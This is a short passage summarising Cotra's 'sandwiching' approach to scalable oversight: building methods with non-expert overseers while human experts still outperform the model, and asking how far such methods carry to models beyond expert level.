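Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model, and on some tasks there may soon be none. Cotra proposes developing methods while such experts still exist, and testing them on several tasks and with non-experts of different abilities. If a method works in all these tests, she sees no particular reason for it to stop working when a model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Her argument is weaker for a model far beyond any expert.
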